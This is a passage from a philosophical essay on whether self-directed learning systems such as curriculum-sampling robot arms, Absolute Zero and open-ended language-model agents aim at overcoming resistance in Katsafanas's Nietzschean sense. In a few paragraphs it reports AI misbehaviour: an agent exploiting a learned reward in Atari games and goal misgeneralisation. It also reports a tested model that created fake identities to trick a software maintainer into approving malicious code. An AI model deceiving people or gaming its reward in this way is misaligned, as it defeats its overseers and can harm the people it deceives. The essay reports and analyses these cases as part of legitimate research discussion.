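Difficulty scores avoid the problem if the environment contains no such goals. Florensa and colleagues assume that if the robot can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. Rutherford and colleagues say their method applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Both assumptions are reasonable for a simulated maze, but they would be much less safe for an agent that could choose any goal, such as predicting tomorrow's share prices.

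A deterministic task can also look random to the agent. A robot that sees only part of a maze may be unable to tell whether to turn left or right at a junction. If it succeeds half the time by guessing, it gets the same score as a robot that is halfway to mastering a skill.

In Absolute Zero, a task that made the solver guess a random digit would earn the proposer about 0.9, more than any goal in the table, because the solver would be right only about one time in ten. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept only programs that always give the same output for the same input. To save computing time, they run each program only twice and compare the outputs. If this were the only check, a program that tosses a fair coin would pass half the time.

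The test also doesn't rule out a deterministic program whose answer the solver can only guess. A program might do a very long calculation and report whether the result is odd. If the solver can't follow the calculation, it will be right about half the time and the proposer will earn about 0.5. The solver may later learn a method that works, but the proposer's reward is the same whether or not it ever does.

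Learning progress handles noise better in principle, but it has to be estimated. If the arm had a coin-flip task and compared its last 300 results with the 300 before them, chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.03. With only ten results in each set, the average difference would be about 0.18, almost as large as the real progress on the improving goal in the table. Taking the absolute value makes this worse, because chance rises and falls no longer cancel out. Using more results reduces the error but makes the system slower to notice real improvement. Colas and colleagues acknowledge a similar delay in their own estimator. This delay can keep the arm practising a task after it has mastered it.

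Another kind of learning progress applies to prediction. In a position paper, Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes an intrinsic reward based on Schmidhuber's work:

reward = loss of the older model − loss of the newer model

The loss measures how badly each model predicts the same stretch of observations. Random static gives no reward over time, because updating the model doesn't help it predict static. A pattern that the model already predicts perfectly gives no reward either. Csaky doesn't take the absolute value, so the reward is negative when the model gets worse at predicting. Under a rule like Csaky's applied to skills, the forgotten skill that comes first under the robot arm's rule would come last.

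Progress scores can't distinguish an impossible goal from one the agent is about to become able to reach, because the success rate for both has always been zero. The system has to try such goals at random until it reaches one, which is why the arm chooses 40% of its goals at random. MAGELLAN starts with entirely random choices and reduces them to 20%.

### Gains over random choice

Researchers usually test these scores by comparing them with picking goals at random. Random choice did very poorly in the ant maze, because the ant spent so many attempts on points it couldn't yet reach. Florensa and colleagues also tried rewarding the ant for getting closer to randomly chosen goals, but this didn't help, because the ant learned to stand still. In another maze, with several paths and a simpler robot, their method raised average success over all the reachable points from 1.4% in the first round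 of training to 53% by the tenth and 98% by the hundredth.

They also compared their method in the ant experiments with SAGG-RIAC, an older system that looks for regions of goals with high learning progress. The ant learned faster with the difficulty band. They attribute this to how SAGG-RIAC divides the space of goals, which concentrated its choices in regions it had already divided finely. Because the two systems differed in other ways, the result doesn't show that difficulty is a better guide than progress.

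Colas and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, with a version of their robot arm that picks its tasks at random. After the arm had learned four tasks, they shifted its perception of one cube by 0.05 units, as large as the error the task allowed. The arm's success at pushing that cube collapsed. It took 78,000 attempts to recover 95% of its earlier average performance with random choice and 43,000, about 45% fewer, with learning progress. Using the absolute value of learning progress helped here, because the fall in success led the arm to practice the damaged skill again.

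They also added up to seven distracting tasks, in which the arm had to push cubes that were out of reach and moving at random. With four achievable tasks and seven distractions, an arm that chose tasks at random would make about 64% of its attempts on the distractions. The advantage of choosing tasks by learning progress grew with the number of distractions. But 40% of the arm's choices were still random, so it would make about a quarter of its attempts on tasks it couldn't do.

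Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN on a larger version of the same problem. The agent, a small language model, plays a text game called Little-Zoo, where it can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. To grow a lion, it must water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore, and then feed the grown herbivore to the lion cub. The agent was given 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible, often because a necessary object was missing. Only about one goal in a thousand involved growing a carnivore, so an agent choosing goals at random would try such goals only a few hundred times in 500,000 attempts.

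Gaven and colleagues repeated the experiment eight times for each method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. A version that tracked learning progress for each goal separately never mastered the carnivores, because it learned nothing about a goal before trying it. On goals the agents had not practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the version that tracked goals separately.

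Another version, which used goals that experts had sorted into groups, learned faster than MAGELLAN. The experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, so the system could rule them out together. Much of the difficulty in Little-Zoo is therefore finding out which goals are possible, and a progress score helps with this only after the agent has begun to succeed.

The full game has nearly 20 million goals, about 92% of them impossible. Random exploration would have taken too long to find anything worth practising, so Gaven and colleagues had to use a smaller set with a lower share of impossible goals. They also replaced all the goals with new ones at various points in training. When the agent was making progress with carnivores before the change, MAGELLAN identified similar goals in the new set and the agent carried on with those. But when the agent had mastered the easier categories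 and wasn't making progress on anything, MAGELLAN's estimates were no more useful than those of the other methods.

### When random choice does nearly as well

In Little-Zoo, the methods performed about equally well at picking up objects. These goals are easy and make up 16% of the total, so choosing goals at random provides plenty of practice. Scoring goals well helps most when useful goals are rare.

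Rutherford and colleagues found something similar in their navigation task with one robot. They tested each trained robot on 10,000 random solvable levels, and average success was about the same for every method, including training on purely random levels. Learnability did better on the levels where each robot did worst. In Minigrid, a simple maze game often used for such tests, most methods also did about equally well on levels designed by hand, and learnability again did better on the worst cases. Scoring levels by learnability thus seems to have made the robots more reliable without making them much better on average.

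The results were clearer with four robots moving at once. Choosing levels by regret did not beat choosing them at random, and choosing them by learnability beat both. Selecting goals by a poor score can therefore be no better than selecting them at random. This seems to apply to learning progress too. Colas and colleagues mention an earlier system that estimated progress from errors in the agent's predictions of reward, and it did no better than random choice.

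Rutherford and colleagues also tested a score that rewards only difficulty, 1 − p. It worked as well as learnability when they removed the unsolvable levels in advance. When they left those levels in, it did badly because unsolvable levels scored highest. Absolute Zero later adopted this formula with a rule that gives no reward when the solver never succeeds, so nobody has to know in advance which problems have solutions. The players in the monster game who looked for low success rates had no such rule to keep them away from the random family.

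### What self-play has achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on standard programming and mathematics problems that it had not trained on. They started from a general and a programming-specialised version of a language model with seven billion parameters. The specialised version's average score rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems chosen by people, scored 48.6.

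This 1.8-point lead partly reflects a different starting point, because the earlier model began from the general version. When Absolute Zero also began from that version, it scored 46.8, which was 1.8 points behind the earlier model. Getting so close without any problems from outside is still remarkable. Although Absolute Zero practised only on programs, its mathematics results improved by 10.9 points from the general version and 15.2 from the specialised one.

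These gains don't show that rewarding difficulty works, since the model would presumably learn something from solving almost any sensible set of problems. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the general version of the system one at a time.

| Version of Absolute Zero | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
| Complete system | 46.8 |
| No training for the proposer | 45.4 |
| Proposer not shown earlier problems | 43.8 |
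| Only problems about predicting outputs | 43.3 |

In the third row, the model still writes the problems but is not rewarded for making them difficult. That version gains 5.6 points, compared with 7 for the complete system, so the reward for difficulty accounts for about a fifth of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues say that training the proposer may not be the most important part at present.

Varied problems seem to have helped the model more than problems of the right difficulty. The proposer normally sees some earlier problems and is told to write something different. Without these examples, the score falls by 3 points, and it falls by 3.5 if the model practises only one kind of problem. These are single comparisons on one model, so the exact differences may not mean much.

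Self-play also has limits that depend on the model. On tasks like those it trained on, a version with three billion parameters appeared to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while the versions with seven and 14 billion kept improving. On the other tests, the three versions' average scores rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, in order of size. A model from a different family, Llama, gained 3.2 points from self-play, but 4.5 from training on problems that people had chosen. The general version's programming average improved, but its score on one of the three programming tests fell by 1.9 points.

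Rewarding difficulty doesn't by itself prevent such stalls. If the proposer can generate only a few kinds of problem, it can make them harder without teaching the solver anything new. It also has to estimate what is difficult for a solver that keeps changing. In Absolute Zero, the same model plays both roles, so a weak solver comes with a weak proposer, which may help explain why the smaller models gained less.

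*G-Zero* (2026) later extended self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) added a judge to the challenger and solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* presents Marvo, which builds on R-Zero to train a model that answers questions about images and can use tools. The paper argues that R-Zero's reward is an unreliable guide to whether a question will teach the solver to use its tools. A solver can be uncertain about a question for reasons unrelated to tools, so a challenger rewarded only for uncertainty may give it questions that don't teach tool use.

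Some of the most impressive open-ended systems of 2026 don't score the difficulty of goals. Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents, for example, are programs that rewrite themselves, including the part that decides how to rewrite them. The system keeps an archive of versions and tends to pick the next parent from those that perform well and have produced few working descendants. On programming tasks, its gains matched those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system whose procedure for improving itself was partly fixed. It did significantly better than such systems at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. When Zhang and colleagues removed either the self-improvement or the archive, the system made little or no progress.

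The rule for choosing parents favours successful versions but also gives neglected ones a chance, so it is closer to encouraging variety than to seeking resistance. Zhang and colleagues note that the tasks were fixed, so their results don't establish that such improvement can continue without limit. Agents can also gain skills when nobody scores their goals. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) found this in *Is this machine playing?*, where language models were left to themselves on a simulated island.

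## Whether a goal-generating system aims at overcoming resistance

Overcoming resistance would be a constitutive aim of a machine activity if every instance of the activity aimed at it, and if aiming at it were part of what made something an instance of that activity. To apply these conditions, we have to specify the activity. The robot arm with its cubes picks a task and then makes a series of movements. Absolute Zero, the language model that practises on its own problems, writes a problem and then tries to solve it. Agents like the one that wrote itself a password generator also pick tasks and carry them out, but nothing rewards them for difficulty.

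We also need a sense of "aim" that doesn't decide the matter in advance. On Katsafanas's view, people can aim at power without knowing it, so aiming doesn't require conscious desire, which these machines presumably lack. We can say, then, that a system aims at something if its workings tend to bring that thing about and to correct its course when it goes astray. This definition is loose, so if the machines don't aim at resistance in this sense, they won't in a stricter one either.

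### Drives and goal samplers

Drives and goal samplers have much in common, although neither Katsafanas nor the engineers make the comparison. Katsafanas separates the aim of a drive, which is a lasting form of activity, from the objects it takes up and drops. Similarly, an autotelic system has a range of possible goals, called its goal space, and a particular goal it is currently pursuing. When a robot arm has pushed a cube to one spot, the sampler selects another goal, much as a painter who finishes one picture looks for another to paint. The arm doesn't need anyone to give it a task, and Katsafanas holds that drives also create occasions for their expression instead of waiting for them.

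He also thinks drives change how things look to a person. In his example from Nietzsche, somebody laughs at us as we walk through a marketplace. Depending on which drive is active, one person hardly notices, another gets angry and a third wonders about the nature of laughter. The arm's policy likewise responds differently to the same two cubes when it receives a different goal. But that goal may change with the next attempt, whereas a drive lasts for years.

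All of this would be equally true of the version of the arm that picks its tasks at random. To have the power aim, a system must also pick goals *because of* the resistance they offer, and the designs differ in this respect.

| On Katsafanas's account | Robot arm | Absolute Zero | Prompted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting aim takes up changing objects | New goals from a fixed range | New problems, with no fixed list | New tasks, described in words |
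| A person looks for resistance | The sampler favours tasks where success rates are changing | The proposer earns most for problems the solver rarely solves | Nothing rewards difficulty |
| She wants resistance in the activity itself | The policy loses a point for every step before the goal | The solver earns the same for easy and hard problems | Some agents add rules that make a task harder |
| No object ends the seeking | Every goal scores zero once progress stops | Reward remains while the solver is unreliable at something | A program keeps restarting or prompting the agent |
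| The aim helps make her behaviour action | The arm can pursue goals without the preference | The model can write and solve problems without the reward | The agents pursue goals with no such reward |

### Hard goals and easy routes

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.61 after 50, so training favours the shorter route to a goal. The arm's reward has this effect even without discounting, because it is −1 for every step at which the goal is unmet. The total reward is about −10 for a 10-step route and −50 for a 50-step route.

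Resistance can come from a route's unreliability as well as its length. If the short route worked 60% of the time and the long one always did, the short one would be worth about 0.54 and training would favour the long one. In both cases, the policy learns whichever way of reaching the goal involves the least resistance overall. Most people in Kool and colleagues' card experiment similarly chose the easier deck. Leffler argues against Katsafanas that some human actions aim in the opposite direction from power, and the arm's movements are like this by design.

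The arm's movements therefore fail the condition that every instance must aim at resistance. Its choices of task come closer to meeting it, but 40% of them are random. *HERAKLES* (2025), a system for language-model agents, also separates choosing goals from acting on them. Its sampler gives priority to the goals with the most learning progress, and a separate policy carries them out.

Absolute Zero seems more promising because one model writes and solves the problems, but it earns a separate reward for each role. The proposer's reward rises as the solver fails more often, and the solver's reward doesn't depend on difficulty. The only link between them is that the proposer earns nothing if the solver never succeeds. The aim Katsafanas describes is to meet resistance *and* overcome it, and neither reward measures that combination very well.

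A defender of the Nietzschean reading could say that each of the arm's movements is part of a larger activity, its whole course of practice, which does seek resistance. Katsafanas makes a similar argument about the pen moving across the page. But as Silk objects, this reasoning would give every action any aim that a whole life has.

A comparison with games improves the reply. A squash player picks an opponent of about her own level and then tries to win each point with as little trouble as possible. The philosopher Bernard Suits, whom Cloos and colleagues cite, defined playing a game partly as voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles. A golfer accepts the rule against carrying the ball to the hole, and then takes as few strokes as she can. It is thus quite normal to choose a task for its difficulty and then avoid difficulty in carrying it out, and the arm is organised in a similar way.

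This reply shows that a system as a whole can seek resistance even if its policy is efficient, but it doesn't show that the policy's movements share that aim. If the squash player's opponent stopped trying in the middle of a rally, she would lose part of what she came for. If an engineer tilted the arm's table so that the cube slid to its target, the policy would learn to let it slide. The sampler would turn to other tasks only later, when the success rate had levelled off. Resistance affects which task the arm practises, but the arm gains nothing by meeting more of it during the task. Katsafanas wants more than this, since he says he aims to write his chapter in a way that creates difficulties.

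### Improving and overcoming

Even the choice of task depends on learning progress, which is not quite the same as resistance. Suppose the arm has also learned to lift a weight near the limit of its motors, and succeeds every time. The task is as strenuous as ever, but its success rate stays at 100%, so learning progress is zero and the sampler will pick the task only at random.

The difficulty scores are no better here, because they measure how often the system fails, not how hard it works. A marathon runner who always finishes would score zero on all of them. On Katsafanas's account, she still fulfils the power aim to a high degree, since that depends on how great the resistance is and how hard she works against it. Gaven and colleagues count it as a strength of learning-progress methods that they don't get stuck on goals where progress has levelled off. That is a strength for a robot that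 is supposed to acquire skills, but a runner whose progress has levelled off isn't stuck, because she can still fulfil the power aim by running marathons.

Learning progress can also be high when a system overcomes nothing, because a decline counts as much as an improvement. An arm getting worse at pushing cubes isn't overcoming anything, although one could fairly say that the lost skill now offers resistance again.

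*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests a variant for agents that can adapt to a task over several attempts. It would compare how well the agent did *after adapting* at two points in training:

progress(g) = |performance after adapting now − performance after adapting earlier|

An agent might always fail on its first attempt at a new maze and always find the way out by the fifth. It would meet and overcome resistance in every maze, but its progress by this measure would be zero, because its performance after adapting would never change.

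One reply is to redefine resistance. On Leffler's working definition of power, the resistance in learning the guitar is whatever the player has not yet mastered. Gaining mastery and overcoming resistance are then nearly the same, and learning progress (without the absolute value) is a reasonable measure of both. This makes the match much closer, but it changes Katsafanas's theory. A climber who returns every summer to a rock face she has mastered would no longer gain power by climbing it. Mastery also looks like a definite state that one could reach, and Katsafanas denies that drives aim at such states.

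An engineer could instead reward effort, for example by multiplying success by the energy used. That would give the marathon runner a high score, but it would also reward the arm for waving about before it pushes the cube. The score would have to exclude pointless effort, as Katsafanas excludes the squash player's broken racket. Nothing seems to make this impossible, so the difference between improving and overcoming comes from the scores engineers have chosen rather than from a limit on machines.

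### When nothing is left to learn

Suppose the arm masters every task it can do and never succeeds at the others. Its learning progress is then zero on every task, so all tasks get the same score. The part of the sampler's formula that divides practice according to progress becomes zero divided by zero, and a programmer has to decide what should happen next.

By contrast, a man with the aggressive drive that Katsafanas describes doesn't become indifferent when nobody provokes him. A person who badly wanted resistance would presumably be restless once she had mastered every task within reach. She might handicap herself, as a strong chess player does when she starts a game without her queen. The arm can't do this, because engineers fixed its range of goals, and its sampler wouldn't favor a handicap that the arm could never learn to overcome.

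Giving the system more goals postpones the problem, perhaps indefinitely. Absolute Zero can always write a longer program, so its proposer can keep earning rewards as long as the solver gets some problems right only sometimes. But if the solver became perfect, no problem would earn the proposer a reward, so the reward would no longer favour one kind of problem over another.

A defender could rightly add that a drive with no possible object wouldn't achieve anything either, but the drive would still press for an outlet. Engineers could imitate this by rewarding unfamiliar activities more the longer the system went without a challenge. Because the system's indifference depends on a detail of the design, it is the least serious of the differences.

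### What training selects for

So far we have inferred the system's aim from the formula used to train it, but its designers chose that formula, and the trained system need not adopt it as its own aim. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a common arrangement in which a designer has a purpose in mind for a separate learning agent. The reward then expresses which behavior the designer prefers. Colas and colleagues presumably wanted their arm to learn efficiently and used learning progress as a means to that.

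The reward may fail to capture what the designer wants. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which programs played Atari games for rewards from a learned estimate. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to fetch a key. The estimate rewarded being near success, so the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, the program moved back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. These programs did what their rewards favoured, so the examples show only that a reward can differ from its designer's goal.

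According to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a trained system can also learn to pursue the wrong goal competently even when its reward is correct, if the true goal is correlated with something else. Suppose that, while Absolute Zero is training, the problems its solver can barely manage are all long. A tendency to write barely solvable problems and a tendency to write long ones would then earn the same reward, so training couldn't favour either. If the solver later became good at long problems, further training would correct the tendency to write long ones, but nothing would correct it if training had already stopped.

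One way to test this is to freeze the trained proposer, pair it with a much stronger or weaker solver, and show it the new solver's results. If the proposer adjusts the difficulty of its problems to suit the new solver, it has learned something like an aim at difficulty. If it keeps writing the same long problems, it has only learned to produce a kind of problem that was difficult for the original solver.

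Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from tests of Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model. The model created fake identities and tried to trick the maintainer of a piece of software into approving malicious code. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach a goal that was programmed. The incident supports the view that a system's goals can go beyond those its makers specify, but it doesn't show whether a system rewarded for difficulty comes to aim at difficulty.

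Safety researchers also write that trained agents tend to "seek power", which is a different claim from Nietzsche's despite the similar wording. *Open Problems* uses the phrase for an agent's tendency to gain power as a means to its goals. This kind of power is closer to what Huddleston calls capacities, and an agent with a lot of it may meet *less* resistance.

Someone who thinks Absolute Zero does aim at overcoming resistance could appeal to the Nietzsche scholar John Richardson. He holds that a drive is a disposition that exists because selection favoured a certain result, and that this result is the drive's goal. Training selects for difficulty in Absolute Zero's proposer, so difficulty would be its goal, whatever goes on inside the model. Katsafanas doubts part of this, because a typical ascetic has a strong disposition towards sex as a result of natural selection but doesn't value it.

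Katsafanas's objection concerns what people value, so it does not rule out that selection could give a drive its *aim*. But that aim would depend only on the drive's history. The proposer would still have it even if it were now writing long problems that had become too easy for the solver. The proposer would not be correcting its course, so it would not meet even the generous sense of "aim" adopted here.

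The arm's sampler doesn't have this problem, because it is a fixed rule rather than a product of training. It repeatedly recalculates learning progress from new test results and adjusts its choices accordingly. So the sampler does have an aim in the generous sense, but that aim is learning progress.

### Agents without a reward for difficulty

Two studies looked at what language-model agents do when they choose their own tasks and nothing rewards difficulty. Nachkov and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, in a loop of planning, writing code and reading the results. They instructed it to propose its own task if a user gave it none. It could read and write files, including one that served as its memory between runs.

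The agent was very good at the tasks it set itself, as one would expect if they offered little resistance. It didn't explore its files unless the instructions encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. When it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it tended to propose the task again. Users could steer it towards something more novel, but it didn't save their advice, so the effect soon wore off. When users gave it deliberately vague tasks, it sometimes gave up too early or didn't explore enough. This behaviour is nearly the opposite of the power aim, since the agent repeated easy tasks and gave up on hard ones.

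Cloos and colleagues used much stronger models, in a world that was new to the models. They put thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, built on Claude Opus 4.7, on separate simulated islands for thirty hours each, with instructions that didn't include a task. Each island had high platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the island reset and the agent started a new conversation, but it kept its notes.

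Most of the agents stacked towers, climbed the platforms, arranged cubes into pictures and invented versions of sports. Several set themselves challenges that served no further purpose. One placed eight cubes around a monument and tried to hop the full circle without touching the ground. Another tried to put a cube on top of all eleven platforms within an hour. A third recorded fifty cycles of juggling, then found from the timings that it had been picking the cube up again before it really flew, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

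The juggling is probably the best evidence in either study for something like the power aim. After succeeding, the agent rejected its success as too easy. Another agent began with simple throwing and catching, and over many hours added greater heights, timing rules and more objects. The arm can't make a mastered game harder in this way because its range of goals is fixed.

But much of what the agents did doesn't fit the aim of overcoming resistance. In each of twenty-five consecutive sessions, one agent drew a new figure on the ground, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. It checked its list of earlier figures and picked something that was missing. The agent that had invented bowling spent the second half of its run in a similar way. These agents looked for variety, and variety need not bring more resistance, as the example of the diner with the long menu shows. The agent that drew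 the anchor had also written in its notes, falsely, that climbing was a dead end, and it never got onto a platform.

The agents also needed help to keep going. In early runs they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, so Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly restart. Whenever an agent stopped, a program told it to "just continue doing whatever you want to do". Some agents replied to several of these messages in a row with only a full stop. A drive, as Katsafanas describes it, supplies its own pressure to act, but some of the pressure on these agents came from the program.

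The instructions, which described Eko as naturally curious and easily bored, could also explain some of the challenges. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without this description and with a shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But these agents were still asked, in the template for their notes, to record techniques, mistakes and untested hypotheses, which itself encourages experimenting.

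The choice of model made a bigger difference. With the full instructions, five agents built on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or editing their files. When another model rated the Claude runs for signs of play, such as inventing rules and challenges, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If a taste for self-imposed difficulty came with pursuing goals as such, it should not depend so heavily on the model.

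Cloos and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour without claiming to know what mechanism produces it. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has processed many accounts of people who set themselves pointless challenges, and it may imitate them. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned things about a world they had never seen. In a later test, agents with thirty hours of notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without notes. This shows that the agents learned, but not that they had been looking for resistance. A defender can reasonably say that some of these agents sometimes acquired an aim at resistance, wherever it came from, but a constitutive aim has to be present in every instance.

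### Removing the preference for difficulty

The other condition is that the aim must be part of what makes something an action. We can test this by removing the preference for difficulty and seeing what remains. The arm that picks its tasks at random still reaches, pushes and stacks. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training Absolute Zero's proposer, the model still wrote problems, solved them and improved.

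This doesn't settle the matter, because Katsafanas could say that the random arm behaves but no longer acts, like people who move chess pieces without trying for checkmate. To judge whether he would be right, we need an account of action that isn't already defined in terms of difficulty.

Huddleston's minimal account in *Normativity and the Will to Power* defines an action as behaviour guided by a goal that the agent in some way represents to itself. The arm's policy receives its goal as an input and moves accordingly. It is debatable whether this counts as representing a goal to itself, but the answer is the same for both versions of the arm. Fourie reports the philosopher Christian List's definition of an intentional agent as one that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. How the arm got its goal makes no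 difference under this definition either.

Enactivists hold a stricter view that leads to the same result. They base agency on the organisation of living things, and require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and to regulate its exchanges with the environment. Fourie cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who conclude on these grounds that current language models aren't agents. A reward for difficult problems would not supply any of the features that enactivists find missing. These accounts differ on whether machines act, but on all of them the answer doesn't depend on a preference for difficulty.

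It would be strange if the preference for learning progress decided whether a push is an action. Suppose two arms with identical policies push identical cubes along the same path, but the first arm's task was chosen for its learning progress and the second's was chosen at random. Only the first push would be an action. The same problem would arise within a single arm, since it chooses some of its tasks at random. It could make two identical pushes a minute apart, and only one would be an action.

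A defender could reply that the arm has the preference all the time, even when a random draw picks the task, just as a drive can exist while inactive. This reply avoids the odd result within one arm, but not between two arms. It also weakens the claim that each action aims at resistance to the claim that each action belongs to an agent that generally seeks resistance. Katsafanas needs the stronger claim to conclude that everyone has a reason to seek resistance in whatever they do.

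The Nietzschean reading is easier to defend if it is about a narrower activity than action, namely choosing tasks by their learning progress. This activity has a constitutive aim, because a choice that didn't aim at progress wouldn't be part of it. But that is true by definition, like the claim that people who drive while obeying the traffic laws aim to obey them. The activity is also optional, like chess. An engineer can end it by setting the share of random choices to 100%, and the arm will still push cubes.

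## Trivial goals, harmful goals and human limits

Even if an agent aims at overcoming resistance, that aim doesn't settle which resistances are worth overcoming, since it can make almost any activity harder, including pointless and cruel ones. Philosophers have raised this objection to Katsafanas. Engineers met the same problem separately when AI agents that followed learning progress spent much of their time on dull variations of tasks they already knew.

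### Chicken wings and firewood

In *Normativity and the Will to Power*, Huddleston uses a chicken-wing contest as an example of a pointless challenge. He could try to eat as many hot wings as possible in a short time, or spend that time on a video call with an old friend. The contest offers more resistance, but he plainly has more reason to call his friend. Katsafanas can agree, because he thinks reasons from power are pro tanto, so other values can outweigh them.

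The contest is hard mostly because of the quantity. The twentieth wing is harder to eat than the tenth, but it isn't a new kind of challenge. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes something similar in learning agents. A robot in a kitchen could go on forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly new ways. Its learning progress would be real, because it couldn't make each arrangement before, but it might never move on to cooking.

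They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They treated 15 of the game's tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, as interesting. They then added 90 tasks that repeat these, such as collecting two, five or ten pieces of wood, and labelled them boring. A further 1,023 tasks represented challenges far too hard for the agent, which always failed at them.

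Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, ten times each. The first chose its tasks at random, and the second chose them by learning progress. The third also used learning progress, but a language model, GPT-3, predicted which other tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do. The system multiplied the weight of every task GPT-3 classified as boring by 0.001, so the agent almost never practised it. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time.

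| How the agent chose tasks | Learned, of 105 possible tasks | Learned, of the 15 interesting ones | Average success on the interesting ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgments | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Choosing tasks by learning progress worked far better than choosing them at random, partly because it kept the agent away from the 1,023 impossible tasks. But the agent also practised the repetitive tasks a lot, since its success at collecting seven pieces of wood changes during training just as its success at making a pickaxe does. With GPT-3's judgments, the agent learned nearly all the interesting tasks. It also learned more of the boring ones, although it hardly practised them, presumably because making better tools in Crafter often requires collecting the same material several times.

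Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance what counted as boring, and their prompt gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose. The agent did about as well with GPT-3 as with an ideal judge they had built. So GPT-3 could recognise what they considered boring, including tasks that merely renamed another task ("gather wood" for "collect wood"), but this is a weaker ability than a general sense of what is worth learning.

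The method also helped in two other simulated worlds. In BabyAI, a grid of small rooms with 1,364 tasks, the agent typically learned 8 tasks with judgments of interest, 4 with learning progress alone and 1 with random choice. In a kitchen with an unlimited number of tasks, the figures were 13, 2 and 0. The kitchen result is weaker evidence about interest, because GPT-4 proposed the successful agent's tasks while the other two agents got random ones that were mostly too hard. In one example, GPT-4 suggested slicing a potato, picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine, which are sensible next steps for a beginner but not very interesting.

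### Judges of what is interesting

Later systems gave language models a larger role. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model invents a task for a simulated robot and writes the code for the task's environment. The model then compares the task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the model discarded one. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms didn't involve pushing.

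Faldor and colleagues also ran a version without any request for interesting tasks. In long runs where they simply assumed that the robot would succeed, this version produced significantly less varied tasks. They report that it also made less progress, but they measured progress partly by asking a language model whether the tasks were interesting. This measure favours a system that already uses a language model to pick interesting tasks.

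In a 2026 successor, *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco show a model videos of simulated troops fighting in the strategy game StarCraft and ask it to recommend the next interesting task. In one match, the troops gained a clear advantage in numbers but then lost to a single enemy. Their win rate was zero, so a score based on success rates could not have distinguished this task from an impossible one. The model kept them on the task, and their win rate rose to about 80%. In this case, it identified a challenge the troops were about to overcome, which is a different skill from noticing that a task is dull.

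These systems all assume that language models and people find similar things interesting. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings of interest agreed fairly well with people's, but nearly all the models failed to reproduce how widely people's ratings differ. Difficulty accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings, compared with at least 90% for reasoning models, which work at length before they answer.

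Part of this gap may be noise, since each person rated only ten problems. But if the gap is real, it undermines the reason for using a model to judge interest. Engineers added these judgments because scores for difficulty and progress don't distinguish worthwhile challenges from pointless ones. If the model rates problems as interesting mainly because they are hard, the agent will again seek difficulty. This may be less of a danger in Crafter, where the model only has to detect that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting six.

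*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) offers an alternative that doesn't rely on human judgment. It treats interestingness as a prediction, based on past progress, that a system will soon find a shorter way to describe its data. By this measure, an eating contest would quickly become dull, because there is little to learn about eating wings. But the same could be true of a friendship after forty years, so the measure wouldn't explain why Huddleston should call his friend.

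Katsafanas's appeal to other values resembles GPT-3's role in OMNI, since both supply a judgment of worth that the aim itself lacks. But in OMNI, labeling a task "boring" almost completely overrides learning progress, whereas Katsafanas gives power priority and tells people to discard values that conflict with it. An engineer who followed him would discard any of GPT-3's judgments that conflicted with the search for difficulty.

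The judgments also have different sources. Huddleston's affection for his friend is his own, whereas GPT-3's judgments of what is interesting come from what people have written. The agent in Crafter does not make such judgments itself, and an agent with no values of its own would have nothing to weigh against power.

Zhang and colleagues don't try to define what is interesting. They argue that formulas for interest go wrong once a system optimises for them. They expect their language model's judgements to go wrong in the same way, so they suggest correcting the model with further human feedback. This is reasonable for engineers, who need only a judge that works, but it would be less satisfactory in a theory of where reasons come from.

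### Murder as a challenge

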